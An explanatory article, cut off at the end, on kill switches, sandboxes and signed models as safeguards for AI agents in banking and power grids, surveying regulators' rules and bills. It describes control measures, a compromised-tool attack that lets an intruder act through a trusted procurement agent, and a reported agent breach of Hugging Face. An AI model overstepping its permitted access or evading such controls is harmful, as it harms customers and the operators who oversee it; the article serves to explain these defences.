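# Kill switches, sandboxes and signed models as required safeguards for AI in critical infrastructure and finance

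## What kill switches, sandboxes and signed models are

Kill switches, sandboxes and signed models are three safeguards for artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose mistakes could do serious harm. A kill switch is a control outside the AI system that can stop it or cut off its ability to act. A sandbox enforces limits on the files, networks, credentials and tools that the system can reach. A signed model has a digital signature that shows who released its files and that they have not changed since. The ideas are older than modern AI. Factory machines have emergency stops, web browsers confine the pages they load, and phones check an app's signature before installing it. Regulators and legislators have begun to ask for similar measures where AI runs in banks, markets, power grids and other essential services.

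Much of the interest comes from a move "from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions", as the Office of Congressman Lieu put it when announcing a US bill on the subject. AI systems that take actions through software tools, as well as producing text, are usually called agents. In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, published a survey in which 80% of the 105 financial firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), which summarises the survey, cautions that the results describe the firms that took part and not the whole sector.

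Ways to stop these systems seem to be less common. *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026) covers a Wolters Kluwer study that found most banks unprepared to stop a misbehaving model or report its failure. Wolters Kluwer sells compliance software to banks, so the 72% figure suggests a gap but is a poor measure of its size.

### Why finance and critical infrastructure

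A person usually has time to catch a chatbot's wrong answer before acting on it, but an agent that releases payments can repeat one mistake hundreds of times before anyone notices. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, accounted for this difference in a November 2026 guide for its examiners. According to PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026), the guide puts payment bots that act on their own in the highest of four risk levels and treats a crude program that can move money as potentially riskier than an advanced model used only to draft memos.

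Many of these actions are also hard to undo. A bank can ask for a payment back, but once the recipient has moved the money on, recovering it depends on other people's goodwill or on a court. A grid operator can reclose a switch it opened by mistake, but mistakenly closing one onto a line where a crew is working can kill a worker.

Relying on a few suppliers is another risk. If fifty banks use one model, a bad update reaches all fifty on the same day, and none of them can take over another's work. The June draft of the Reserve Bank of India's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026) listed dependence on a few model providers among the risks that banks should consider. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that a congressman cited a worldwide outage of Microsoft's Outlook email service as a sign of how much the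 United States relies on shared technology.

The people who bear the loss often did not choose the system. A company whose wages go to the wrong accounts, or a hospital that loses power, had no say in how much the bank or utility spent on controls. An operator that weighs only its own losses will tend to spend too little on controls, which is the usual economic argument for making a safeguard compulsory.

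### Two invented deployments

Two hypothetical examples illustrate the practical details from here on. The first is a payment agent at a bank. Payments that arrive with a missing bank code or a garbled account number drop out of automatic processing, and clerks used to fix them by hand. The agent now reads each failed payment, looks up the customer's records, corrects the faulty field and releases the payment. It handles 30 payments a minute, averaging $2,000 each, so $60,000 leaves the bank every minute, or $3.6 million an hour. The bank downloaded the model from its developer and runs its own copy on servers rented from a cloud company.

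The other is an assistant in the control room of an electricity grid operator. It forecasts load (the demand for power over the coming hours) and proposes which switches to open or close (switching actions) so that power flows safely around the network. A human controller reads each proposal, accepts or rejects it, and carries out the accepted ones on a separate control system. That system is operational technology (OT), meaning computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The assistant has no connection that would let it move a switch. Its model runs in the provider's data centre, and the grid operator reaches it over a network. The dangers are that a tired controller approves a bad proposal without checking it properly, or that the forecast becomes unavailable during a storm. The OCC's examiners have a similar worry about banks, and PYMNTS reports that the OCC does not count merely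 clicking "approve" as real oversight.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. That would rule out the bank's agent, since releasing $60,000 a minute is both risky and sensitive, and perhaps the grid assistant as well. The survey figures suggest that firms are deploying agents anyway, though many of those agents may do less consequential work.

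### One request, from model to outside system

When a payment fails at the bank because two digits of the account number are swapped, an AI agent handling it follows a pattern that *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces through a popular family of open-source agents. The paper adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

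The failed payment first reaches the agent's runtime, an ordinary program that surrounds the model. The runtime gathers the agent's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, any relevant records and the failed payment into one text, which it passes to the model. The model consists of weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference.

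The output is only more text. It may contain a structured request such as "look up customer 4471", but the model cannot look anything up itself. The runtime reads the request, calls the lookup tool, adds the result to the text and runs inference again. This loop continues until the model's output marks the task as complete or the runtime reaches a set maximum number of steps. At one of these steps, the output is a request to release the corrected payment. The runtime calls the release tool, the bank's payment system accepts the instruction, and the money is on its way to another bank. The payment is now an in-flight action, meaning the AI has already handed it to another system, and switching off the model will not recall it.

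Everything the model does to the world passes through separate software, where an operator can put controls. Pirch and colleagues compare this arrangement to a computer's operating system, with the model as an untrusted user and the runtime as the kernel, the core program that decides what each user may access. They add that security rules written into an agent's instructions enforce nothing, because only the model interprets them and later text can override them. The model may therefore not follow a line in the bank's instructions such as "never release more than $10,000". To enforce that limit, the bank can put it in a tool gateway, a checkpoint outside the model through which all its actions must pass. The gateway can refuse a larger payment whatever the model's output contains.

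Different companies control different parts of this chain. The provider develops or hosts the model. The cloud host owns the computers. The operator is the bank, utility or other body that uses the model in its own service; EU law calls it the "deployer". Which company controls which part differs between the two invented deployments.

| Link | Bank's payment agent | Grid control-room assistant |
|---|---|---|
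| Weights | The bank has its own copy | The provider alone has them |
| Computers that run inference | Cloud host, on the bank's account | Provider |
| Runtime and instructions | Bank | Grid operator |
| Tools and credentials | Bank | Grid operator |
| Outside system | Payment network and receiving bank | Control system, worked by human controllers |

The Reserve Bank of India holds a bank accountable for the outcomes of every model it uses, including any it bought and cannot inspect. The grid operator is in much the same practical position, because it will answer for a blackout even though the provider can change or withdraw the model behind its forecasts.

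### The question each measure answers

A kill switch is a way to stop an AI system. An article on Mondaq, a legal publishing site, defines the term broadly, as any technical means of preventing access to technology, and notes that the simplest way is to disconnect the user from the data centre. The effect depends partly on where the operator cuts access. The bank could stop inference, withdraw the agent's credentials or close the tool gateway, and each leaves a different amount of work unfinished. Time to stop also matters. It runs from the first wrong action to the last, and includes the time needed to detect the fault, decide to stop the system and carry out the stop. If this takes ten minutes and every payment released in that time is wrong, even a bank with a good switch will have sent 300 bad payments worth about $600,000.

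A sandbox limits what an AI system can reach. The bank's agent needs to read failed payments and customer records, correct a few fields and call the release tool. It does not need email, the open web or the contracts archive, so a well-built sandbox blocks access to them.

A signed model lets its users check that it is the model they approved. The publisher computes a short fingerprint of the model's files and signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the files against the signature. Changing even one of the model's billions of numbers makes the check fail. A valid signature is not evidence that the model is accurate or safe, since a careless developer can sign a bad model. To learn the model's history, a buyer needs provenance, a verifiable record of where the model came from and what was done to it.

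The bank can check a signature because it has the files, but the grid operator never receives them and has to rely on its contract and on attestation, a signed statement about what software or model is running or how it was made. This matters because a hosted model can change overnight. The Reserve Bank of India's June draft mentions changes in behaviour caused by a provider's updates, and the OCC's examiners may ask whether a bank's vendors must give warning before they change how their AI works.

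An example from the Australian Cyber Security Centre shows why one safeguard cannot replace another. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because they show a trusted agent taking these actions. A signature check on the model would have passed, since nobody altered the model. A kill switch would have worked only after somebody noticed the attack, while narrower access would have limited the damage from the start.

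### Government shutdowns and regulators' sandboxes

Two of the three terms have second meanings that cause confusion. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. According to Mondaq, this was because Anthropic had no way to separate American users from the rest.

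Newspapers and lawyers also call this a kill switch, but for an operator it is more like a power cut. The government imposed the order on the provider for national security reasons, and no bank or utility chose the moment or had a chance to move to a fallback, the manual process or simpler program that takes over when the AI stops. Customers' contracts offered little protection. Anthropic's standard terms, as Mondaq quotes them, allow it to suspend a service that the law prohibits and exclude liability for the consequences. Hosting the model in the customer's own country would not have helped, because the provider can still shut the service down remotely. Such an order would stop the grid assistant immediately but would not by itself stop the bank's agent, whose weights are on servers that the bank controls.

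An operator therefore needs its own switch, which it can use to stop a single misbehaving agent at any hour without asking anyone. It also needs a separate plan in case someone else uses theirs.

"Sandbox" also has two meanings. A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which firms try out new products under a regulator's supervision. The FCA runs a "supercharged sandbox", and Legal 500 reports that applications to it and to the FCA's AI Lab rose by roughly half in a year, several of them for pilots of payment agents. Outlook Business' *RBI Panel Proposes 26-Point Framework to Build AI in Financial Sector* describes an Indian central bank committee's proposal for an "AI Innovation Sandbox". Taking part in such a scheme places no technical limit on what an agent can reach, so a bank should ask which kind of sandbox a supplier means when it says its product "went through the sandbox".

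### Baselines, and how much a document binds

A baseline is the minimum set of safeguards that every system in a class must have. Regulators can add duties for riskier uses, as the OCC does with its four levels. A baseline can also require very little. "Have a kill switch" and "stop all new payments within five seconds, and prove it every quarter" are both minimum requirements, but a bank could meet the first by providing only a telephone number. Anyone checking compliance has to find out both whether a text requires a measure and what standard, if any, the measure must meet.

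How binding the text is depends on the type of document. Statutes and the regulations made under them are binding, and breaking them can lead to a fine or an order. One example is the EU's AI Act, which, according to Mondaq, lets authorities in some circumstances order the withdrawal of access to a high-risk AI system.

If passed, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the largest providers to keep a means of shutting their systems down. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

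Guidance describes what an authority considers good practice. Ignoring it usually carries no penalty in itself, but it is risky when the authority also inspects the firm. The OCC stated that its guide sets no binding standards and that banks need not grade themselves against it. Lawyers who analysed the guide still advised banks to study it because it previews questions examiners may ask. Advice from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners has even less force over banks, because those agencies do not supervise them.

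Authorities publish drafts for comment, and the final version can differ considerably. The Reserve Bank of India's June draft included kill-switch arrangements, and the final version of December kept them. But Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility* reports that the central bank described the final version as guidance, gave no implementation date and declined to set a uniform standard for kill switches. The central bank also dropped a proposed rule that would have made banks keep records of retired models for at least ten years.

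## Finding out what financial regulators ask for

A compliance officer at the bank with the payment agent has many documents to read, and few of them bind her bank as firmly as she might expect from the headlines. For each one, she needs to know its legal force, whether it applies to her bank, and whether it deals with stopping the agent, confining it or checking where its model came from. The most binding duties are also the oldest. Regulators wrote them for automated share trading, years before banks had AI agents.

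### Automated trading

The EU's version is Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, known in the industry as RTS 6. It adds detail to MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, and has applied to investment firms that trade by algorithm since January 2018. Article 12 requires these firms to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately, as an emergency measure, any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues they use. A firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, trader, desk or client is behind each order, so that it can cancel only the orders from a faulty algorithm.

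Other articles add automatic controls. Firms must limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages they send, to stop bad orders before they reach the market. They must also count how often a trading strategy has run. After a preset number of repeats, the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Real-time alerts must arrive within five seconds of the triggering event. Compliance staff must be able at all times to contact whoever can use the kill function.

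RTS 6 has little on sandboxing or model signing. Firms must test their algorithms in an environment separate from live trading, but this does not limit what an algorithm can access once it goes live. Firms do not have to check digital signatures. The closest requirement is to record every material change to the trading software, including who made it and who approved it.

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the "market access rule", in 2010. It applies to brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or a similar venue, or that let customers do so through them. Their systems must reject an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price, its size or its resemblance to an earlier order suggests a mistake. Only people and accounts that the broker has authorised may use the trading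 systems. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these safeguards, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule. The rule does not mention a kill switch, and a broker could comply without one. In 2013 the SEC fined the broker Knight Capital $12 million under the rule after its faulty software flooded the market with orders.

Both rules apply whatever technique the software uses. If the bank's trading desk let an AI model set the price and timing of its share orders, that would be algorithmic trading under MiFID II, because a computer would decide the details of the orders with little or no human involvement. The payment agent falls outside both rules because a payment is not an order to buy or sell a financial instrument.

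Copying Article 12 into payment rules would not work well either. An exchange will cancel an unmatched order when the firm asks. A released payment cannot be cancelled that way, so the bank would have to hold payments before release to get comparable protection.

### The Reserve Bank of India's guidance

The Reserve Bank of India's draft guidance on model risk, published on 24 June 2026, put the term "kill switch" into banking headlines. Business Today's *RBI wants banks to have an AI 'kill switch'* (2026) summarised it as a rule that no AI model should operate unless someone can shut it down immediately. ThePrint's *A human firmly in the loop* (2026) reported that the central bank wanted a kill switch built into every AI system that lenders use.

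Paragraph 60 of the draft is milder. It says a lender "should establish appropriate risk mitigants", among them "override, suspension, or deactivation mechanisms, including kill-switch arrangements". "Should" marks this as guidance, and "appropriate" leaves the lender to judge what its system needs. The paragraph does not include the word "immediately" or specify who holds the switch, what it cuts off or how often it must be tested. ThePrint's "every" is easier to defend, because the paragraph covers AI models in general and exempts none. A lender with no means of stopping its AI would have to explain why, but one with a slow or untested switch could argue that it had followed the guidance.

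The kill switch, in paragraph 60, comes under human oversight, and the next three paragraphs affect how useful it would be. Paragraph 61 covers over-reliance on a model's output and fatigue among people who make decisions all day. Under paragraph 62, overseers should understand the model well enough to challenge or override it. Paragraph 63 adds a periodic review of overrides, incidents and near misses. If the bank gave the switch to a night-shift technician who had never seen the payment agent work, it would have the mechanism in paragraph 60 but fall short on paragraph 62.

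Paragraph 58 is the closest the draft comes to a sandbox. It covers access controls against unauthorised use or modification, safeguards against cyber risks, and controls on external interfaces and on connections to other companies' systems. Most of these measures protect the model from outsiders, whereas a sandbox limits what the model can reach. Only the controls on interfaces and connections do that, and only partly. The bank could keep every intruder away from its payment agent and still let the agent read the contracts archive.

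Paragraph 53 warns about dependence on a few providers, the updates they make, supply-chain risk, and the difficulty of testing a supplier's model independently. Elsewhere the draft recommends a log of changes, versions and approvals, and contracts that give the lender technical documentation and audit rights. These would help the lender document a model's history. But a log cannot prove that the files on the server are the ones the lender approved, and the draft has no provision for signatures that could.

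Paragraph 43 covers what happens after a model is stopped. A lender's continuity plan should include a fallback in case a model fails, performs worse or becomes unavailable. Without a fallback, staff may hesitate to use the kill switch.

The draft covers eleven kinds of institution, from commercial banks and small co-operative lenders to credit information companies. It binds the companies that build the models only through their contracts with lenders. If the guidance conflicts with the central bank's Directions, which are binding, the Directions prevail. In the press release accompanying the draft, the RBI (2026) traced the project to an August 2024 draft on credit models and an August 2025 committee report on responsible AI, and invited comments until 24 July.

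Dhruv Garg, a lawyer who founded the Indian Governance and Policy Project, told ThePrint that the draft was a commendable milestone but left too much to individual lenders. He wanted a uniform high-risk category for critical uses such as lending decisions, and common tests for whether a model's accuracy is declining. But the central bank's final version of 3 December 2026 leaves the standard for kill switches to each lender. Mint reports that, in exceptional circumstances, lenders may deploy a model before validating it, with suitable controls and approvals. Foreign banks may rely on their group's policies if these are at least as strict as the Indian guidance.

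One change makes the final version more relevant to the payment agent. *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the final version has extra safeguards for AI that generates content, accesses tools and data by itself or carries out actions. The article lists human oversight, verification of outputs, and measures to deal with unexplained or inconsistent results, but not confinement or signatures.

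The central bank also narrowed the guidance by no longer counting a program that follows fixed rules as a model, unless the program relies on statistical, financial or similar techniques. If the bank replaced its AI agent with a simple script that swaps transposed digits and releases the payment, the script would probably fall outside the definition, even though it could send money to the wrong place just as fast. However, the central bank still expects appropriate controls on such tools where they are material to the business, according to Mint.

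### Questions from American examiners

American supervisors have relied more on examinations than on new written guidance. In April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced their older guidance on models, as the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced. The new guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents. A commentary in American Banker agreed that the old framework had suited language models badly, but criticised the regulators for removing it without putting anything in its place for these systems. It predicted that examiners would still ask banks how they tested and monitored them, and that banks would have to work out the standard for themselves.

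Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus of every routine bank examination*, reported by early July that OCC and Federal Reserve examiners were asking about AI governance, vendors and kill switches. Dünya's *Bankalarda yapay zekâya sıkı denetim*, a Turkish newspaper report from 13 October that relies on people close to the examinations, lists questions from all three regulators. They asked what an agent has permission to do, whether the bank can trace its decisions, who approves its transactions, how the bank would stop it, and whether banks use AI developed in China. According to the report, the regulators were gathering information and had not made a shutdown mechanism compulsory.

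Three weeks later, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), the examiners' guide mentioned earlier, which it calls a supervisory framework. The OCC (2026) uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, along with their promise and rapidly advancing capabilities. The framework applies to national banks, federal savings associations, and the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). A bank supervised by the FDIC may face similar questions but is not covered. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) reports that no other federal bank regulator had yet published a framework specifically for AI.

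The OCC framework's wording is even softer than India's. Mayer Brown points out that it describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider, where the Indian draft uses "should". But the framework covers more of the three measures than the Indian draft does. For agents, Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists kill switches, tested fallback processes, limits on how fast an agent can act, and circuit breakers, which halt activity automatically when it crosses a threshold. It also lists least-privilege permissions, which apply the main idea behind a sandbox by giving an agent only the access its task needs.

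According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*, the OCC recognises that an AI system can cause harm while running normally in the technical sense. If the payment agent started sending money to the wrong accounts, its servers would still be up and its software would report no errors. An alarm that detects only crashes would not go off, so nobody would use the kill switch.

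To confine an agent, the framework suggests that a bank write down which data and systems the agent may use, which actions it may take and when a person should review or suspend it. Mayer Brown highlights the advice to state these limits in testable terms. A rule such as "The agent may change the bank code and account number of a failed payment, and nothing else" can be tested by asking the agent to change the amount, while "The agent repairs failed payments" is too vague. The bank may also treat any action outside the limits as a control failure, even if the result looks reasonable.

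The framework also mentions "provenance", but in a looser sense than a verifiable record. Greenberg Traurig describes it as a risk factor that includes whether a bank uses its own models or a third party's. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists the integrity of data and models among the cybersecurity controls. A signature would be a good way to show that a model's files are intact, but none of these law firms mentions one in its account of the framework. A compliance officer who wants signed models will have to argue for them on the general grounds of provenance and integrity.

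The framework is not binding, but Jones Day expects examiners to refer to it when they judge a bank's AI under existing standards, which do have force. Examiners would probably look poorly on a bank whose agent releases payments by itself if the bank had not considered how to stop it.

### DORA, the ECB's letter and Singapore

A bank in the EU has less room for interpretation because the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is a binding regulation. It has applied since 17 January 2025 and covers the computer systems of banks, payment firms, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies. The payment agent falls under DORA, even though DORA is not a law about AI, because a model and the software around it are part of a bank's computer systems.

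Article 9 of DORA comes close to requiring a kill switch and a sandbox. Financial firms must design their network connections so that they can cut or divide them instantly to keep a problem from spreading. They must also limit access to systems and data to what approved functions need. Cutting connections would let the bank isolate the servers on which the agent runs, but it could also interrupt other services. The access limits support a tight sandbox. DORA addresses the origin of a model only through general duties to protect the integrity and authenticity of data, and through rules on contracts with technology suppliers. Firms also need an exit plan for suppliers that support critical functions.

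The EU AI Act adds duties for some financial uses, credit scoring among them, but repairing payments is not one of those uses.

Dünya reports that the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, has also asked them for detailed cybersecurity plans by 31 October 2026. Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, made the request when she wrote to the heads of these banks on 7 July. The plans had to cover faster repair of software flaws, better monitoring of threats, checks on technology suppliers and recovery after an attack. Each bank also had to name the units responsible, the resources they needed and a timetable.

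The ECB's letter was about attackers who use AI against banks, and covered the banks' own AI agents only as a side issue, if at all. Banks' plans were due on October 31 under existing supervision, and no new law took effect that day. The deadline is therefore not evidence that the ECB required kill switches. Large banks could still hardly ignore the letter, because the ECB intended to compare their plans and follow up on any gaps.

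The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed Guidelines on AI Risk Management in November 2025. They would apply to all financial institutions and cover AI agents as well as older kinds of AI. Each institution would keep an inventory of its AI and rate every use by its potential impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it. It would then apply controls in proportion to that rating, in areas such as human oversight, third-party AI, cybersecurity, testing, monitoring and change management. These controls could include kill switches, sandboxes and signed models, but each institution would largely decide how far to use them.

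Breaking MAS guidelines is not an offence, but MAS considers how well an institution follows them when it assesses the institution's risk. The consultation closed on 31 January 2026, and MAS proposed a twelve-month transition period starting when it issues the final guidelines. A bank in Singapore therefore needs to check the issue date as well as the final wording.

### A switch for the whole market

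The controls described so far let a firm stop its own system. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, raised the possibility of market-wide controls at the ECB's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that she and partner institutions are considering whether markets need circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop all trading if faulty AI caused a collapse.

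Simpler circuit breakers already exist, and they respond to a fall in prices whatever its cause. US stock exchanges halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day before mid-afternoon, and again if it falls 13%. If it falls 20%, they close for the day.

Breeden worried that AI agents at different firms might react to the same event in the same way. If many sold at once, each sale would push prices down and could set off more sales. Every firm might have a working kill switch and see no reason to use it, since its agent would be doing what the firm had designed it to do. The Bank is running simulations to learn which features of an agent's design lead to this herding. It is working with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks.

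Breeden's speech imposes no requirements on anyone. She also said that firms were mostly using autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, so the danger is mainly in the future. An exchange or a public authority would probably operate any market-wide kill switch, and a bank would still need its own.

### Are technology-neutral rules enough?

Five of these texts apply to systems that a bank runs itself and are specific enough to compare.

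| Text | Legal force | Who falls under it | Stopping | Confining | Checking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTS 6 | Binding | EU firms that trade by algorithm | Cancel unexecuted orders immediately | Limits on orders | Record of software changes |
| Rule 15c3-5 | Binding | US brokers with market access | Reject bad orders before entry | Authorised users only | Nothing specific |
| DORA | Binding | Most EU financial firms | Cut network connections instantly | Access only for approved functions | General integrity duties |
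| Indian guidance | Guidance | Banks and other lenders in India | Kill-switch arrangements | Access and interface controls (June draft) | Supplier risks and version log (June draft) |
| OCC framework | Resource for examiners | National banks and others under the OCC | Kill switches and circuit breakers | Least-privilege permissions | Provenance and integrity, loosely defined |

All three binding texts are technology-neutral: they apply whether or not the software uses AI. Many regulators think this is right. A customer whose wages go to a stranger suffers the same harm whether AI or older software made the mistake. A law that covered only AI could miss the crude money-moving programs that worry the OCC. Neutral rules also last longer. RTS 6 took effect before large language models came into commercial use, and it covers a trading agent built on one today without any change to its wording.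 Separate AI rules could also leave a bank with two sets of duties for the same payment system.

Breeden was less confident. She told the forum that regulators "must keep asking whether existing, technology-agnostic regulatory frameworks remain sufficient", because those frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She doubted in particular that a person could approve everything an agent does. Someone reviewing the payment agent's work at 30 payments a minute would have two seconds for each one. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the FDIC, similarly told Crosman that an agent can follow one bad action with a thousand more in 20 seconds.

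Her doubts are strongest where many firms are involved. Requiring each firm to control its own system, even with a better kill switch at each bank, cannot prevent a crash in which every system is working as designed.

For a single firm, the evidence favours technology-neutral rules if they are precise. RTS 6 works because it specifies an action (cancel), an object (unexecuted orders) and a speed (immediately), so an inspector can ask the firm to do it and watch. An inspector can test much less under a general duty to manage risk, and adding the words "AI" and "kill switch" does not help much, as the Indian guidance shows. None of these texts has an equivalent of Article 12 for payments. A regulator could write one without mentioning AI, by requiring every bank to be able to hold immediately all unreleased payments from any automated system.

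## Finding out what laws and guidance ask for in critical infrastructure

The compliance manager at the grid operator has fewer rules and less guidance to work from than her counterpart at the bank. She is not covered by the trading rules that require firms to be able to cancel orders, or by central banks' guidance. If her company works in the EU, she has a binding AI law whose main duties have not started yet. If it works in North America, she has older security standards for the grid and several bills that Congress has not passed. Security agencies have also published advice. Many of these texts concern the companies that supply AI, so she has to separate her own duties from those she can only write into a supplier's contract.

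### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them through a "'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must halt in a safe state, the condition in which a stopped system does least harm. Switching everything off does not always achieve that. If a controller stops the grid assistant during a storm, a blank screen may be worse than the last good forecast, clearly marked as out of date.

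Under the same article, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, and ignore or reverse its output. The provider builds the stop button, and Article 26 requires the operator to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. If the operator has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities.

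Article 14 sets no time limit for the halt and does not require anyone to rehearse it. RTS 6, the EU's rule for automated trading, at least requires firms to be able to cancel their orders immediately. An inspector using Article 14 could confirm that a stop button exists and ask what state it leaves the system in, but a button that halts the system slowly might still pass. European standards bodies are writing technical standards that may fill this gap.

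Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must protect a high-risk system against outsiders who try to change how it behaves, including by tampering with its training data or ready-made components. A signature on the model's files would catch one kind of tampering, but the article does not require signatures or sandboxes. In the Act, "sandbox" means a regulator's test scheme.

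These duties depend on whether a use counts as high-risk. The Act lists AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Its preamble gives water-pressure monitoring systems as an example and excludes tools used only for cybersecurity. In finance, the list includes AI that prices life or health insurance for individuals, and AI that assesses a person's creditworthiness, unless it is used to detect fraud. The list does not include lending to companies.

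The grid assistant is a borderline case. Its load forecast probably falls outside, because it helps the operator plan rather than protecting anyone directly. Its switching proposals are harder to classify. A bad one could kill a line worker, which suggests a safety function, but a human controller decides and a separate control system carries out the switching. The Act also exempts listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory work and pose no significant risk. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its reasoning and register the system, so the grid operator can ask to see the assessment.

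The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include electricity supply and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts. A system already in service on the starting date generally has to meet the duties only if its design changes significantly after that date. An assistant installed in 2027 could run for years without an Article 14 stop button, although replacing its underlying model might well count as a significant change. Once the duties apply, a large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a breach.

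### Security standards for the power grid

Grid companies in the United States and much of Canada must already follow rules that come close to requiring all three measures. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, wrote the rules to keep attackers out of control systems, and they do not mention AI.

For its more important control systems, a grid company must be able to see when a vendor is connected remotely and to cut that connection. It must block inbound and outbound network traffic by default and allow only what it has a reason to allow. Before it installs new software, it must verify who supplied it and that nobody has altered it, provided the supplier offers a way to check, usually a digital signature. This condition weakens the rule, because the company has nothing to verify if the supplier doesn't sign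 its software.

How much of this applies to the assistant depends on where it runs and how controllers use it. The standards focus on computers whose failure or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. An assistant that only forecasts tomorrow's load would not qualify, but one that proposes switching actions that controllers carry out immediately might. The check on new software covers only what the grid company installs, so it does not cover the assistant's model, which stays in the provider's data centre. The company would face much stricter duties if it moved the model onto its own control network.

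### The AI Kill Switch Act

Where the NERC standards put every duty on the grid company, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would put the duty to build a switch on the largest AI providers. Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have 90 days after enactment to write the rules. The Secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect essential services from attack. Each covered company would have to keep the technical ability to do four things:

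- stop inference, so that the model produces no more output
- end users' access to the technology
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as a risk
- shut the technology down.

The bill does not define "shut down", so it is unclear what the last item adds to the first two. It could mean deleting running copies, powering down servers or something else.

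Under a second list of gentler measures, the government or the company could slow the model, reduce its computing power, disable one capability, or move the services that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version. The text requires the Secretary to consider these options when writing the rules, along with the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, although Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* describes some of them as measures companies would have to be able to take. The final rules could leave out the backup option, which would help a utility most.

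A company would have to report an incident to the Secretary within 15 days of learning about it. The bill exempts non-public information in the report from freedom-of-information requests. A bank or utility using the same model might therefore not hear about the incident unless the government ordered a shutdown.

If the Secretary determined, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that an incident had occurred, the Secretary could issue an emergency order. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, and the company would have to carry it out "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where it could, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would verify compliance through audits, remote data, on-site inspections or other forensic review. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary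 to reconsider and 60 days to challenge the order in a federal appeals court, but asking for reconsideration would not pause the order.

That audit comes only after an order. The bill does not require a company to demonstrate its kill switch beforehand, although the Secretary could add such a test by rule and would have the power to investigate. The bill also makes an exception for technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them, so a provider whose switch failed on first use could argue that it had 30 days to repair it.

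Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions. A company that only just met the bill's revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so either fine could be ruinous. A company earning fifty times as much would take in $68 million a day and could pay the higher fine with less than a third of that revenue.

### Who would have to comply

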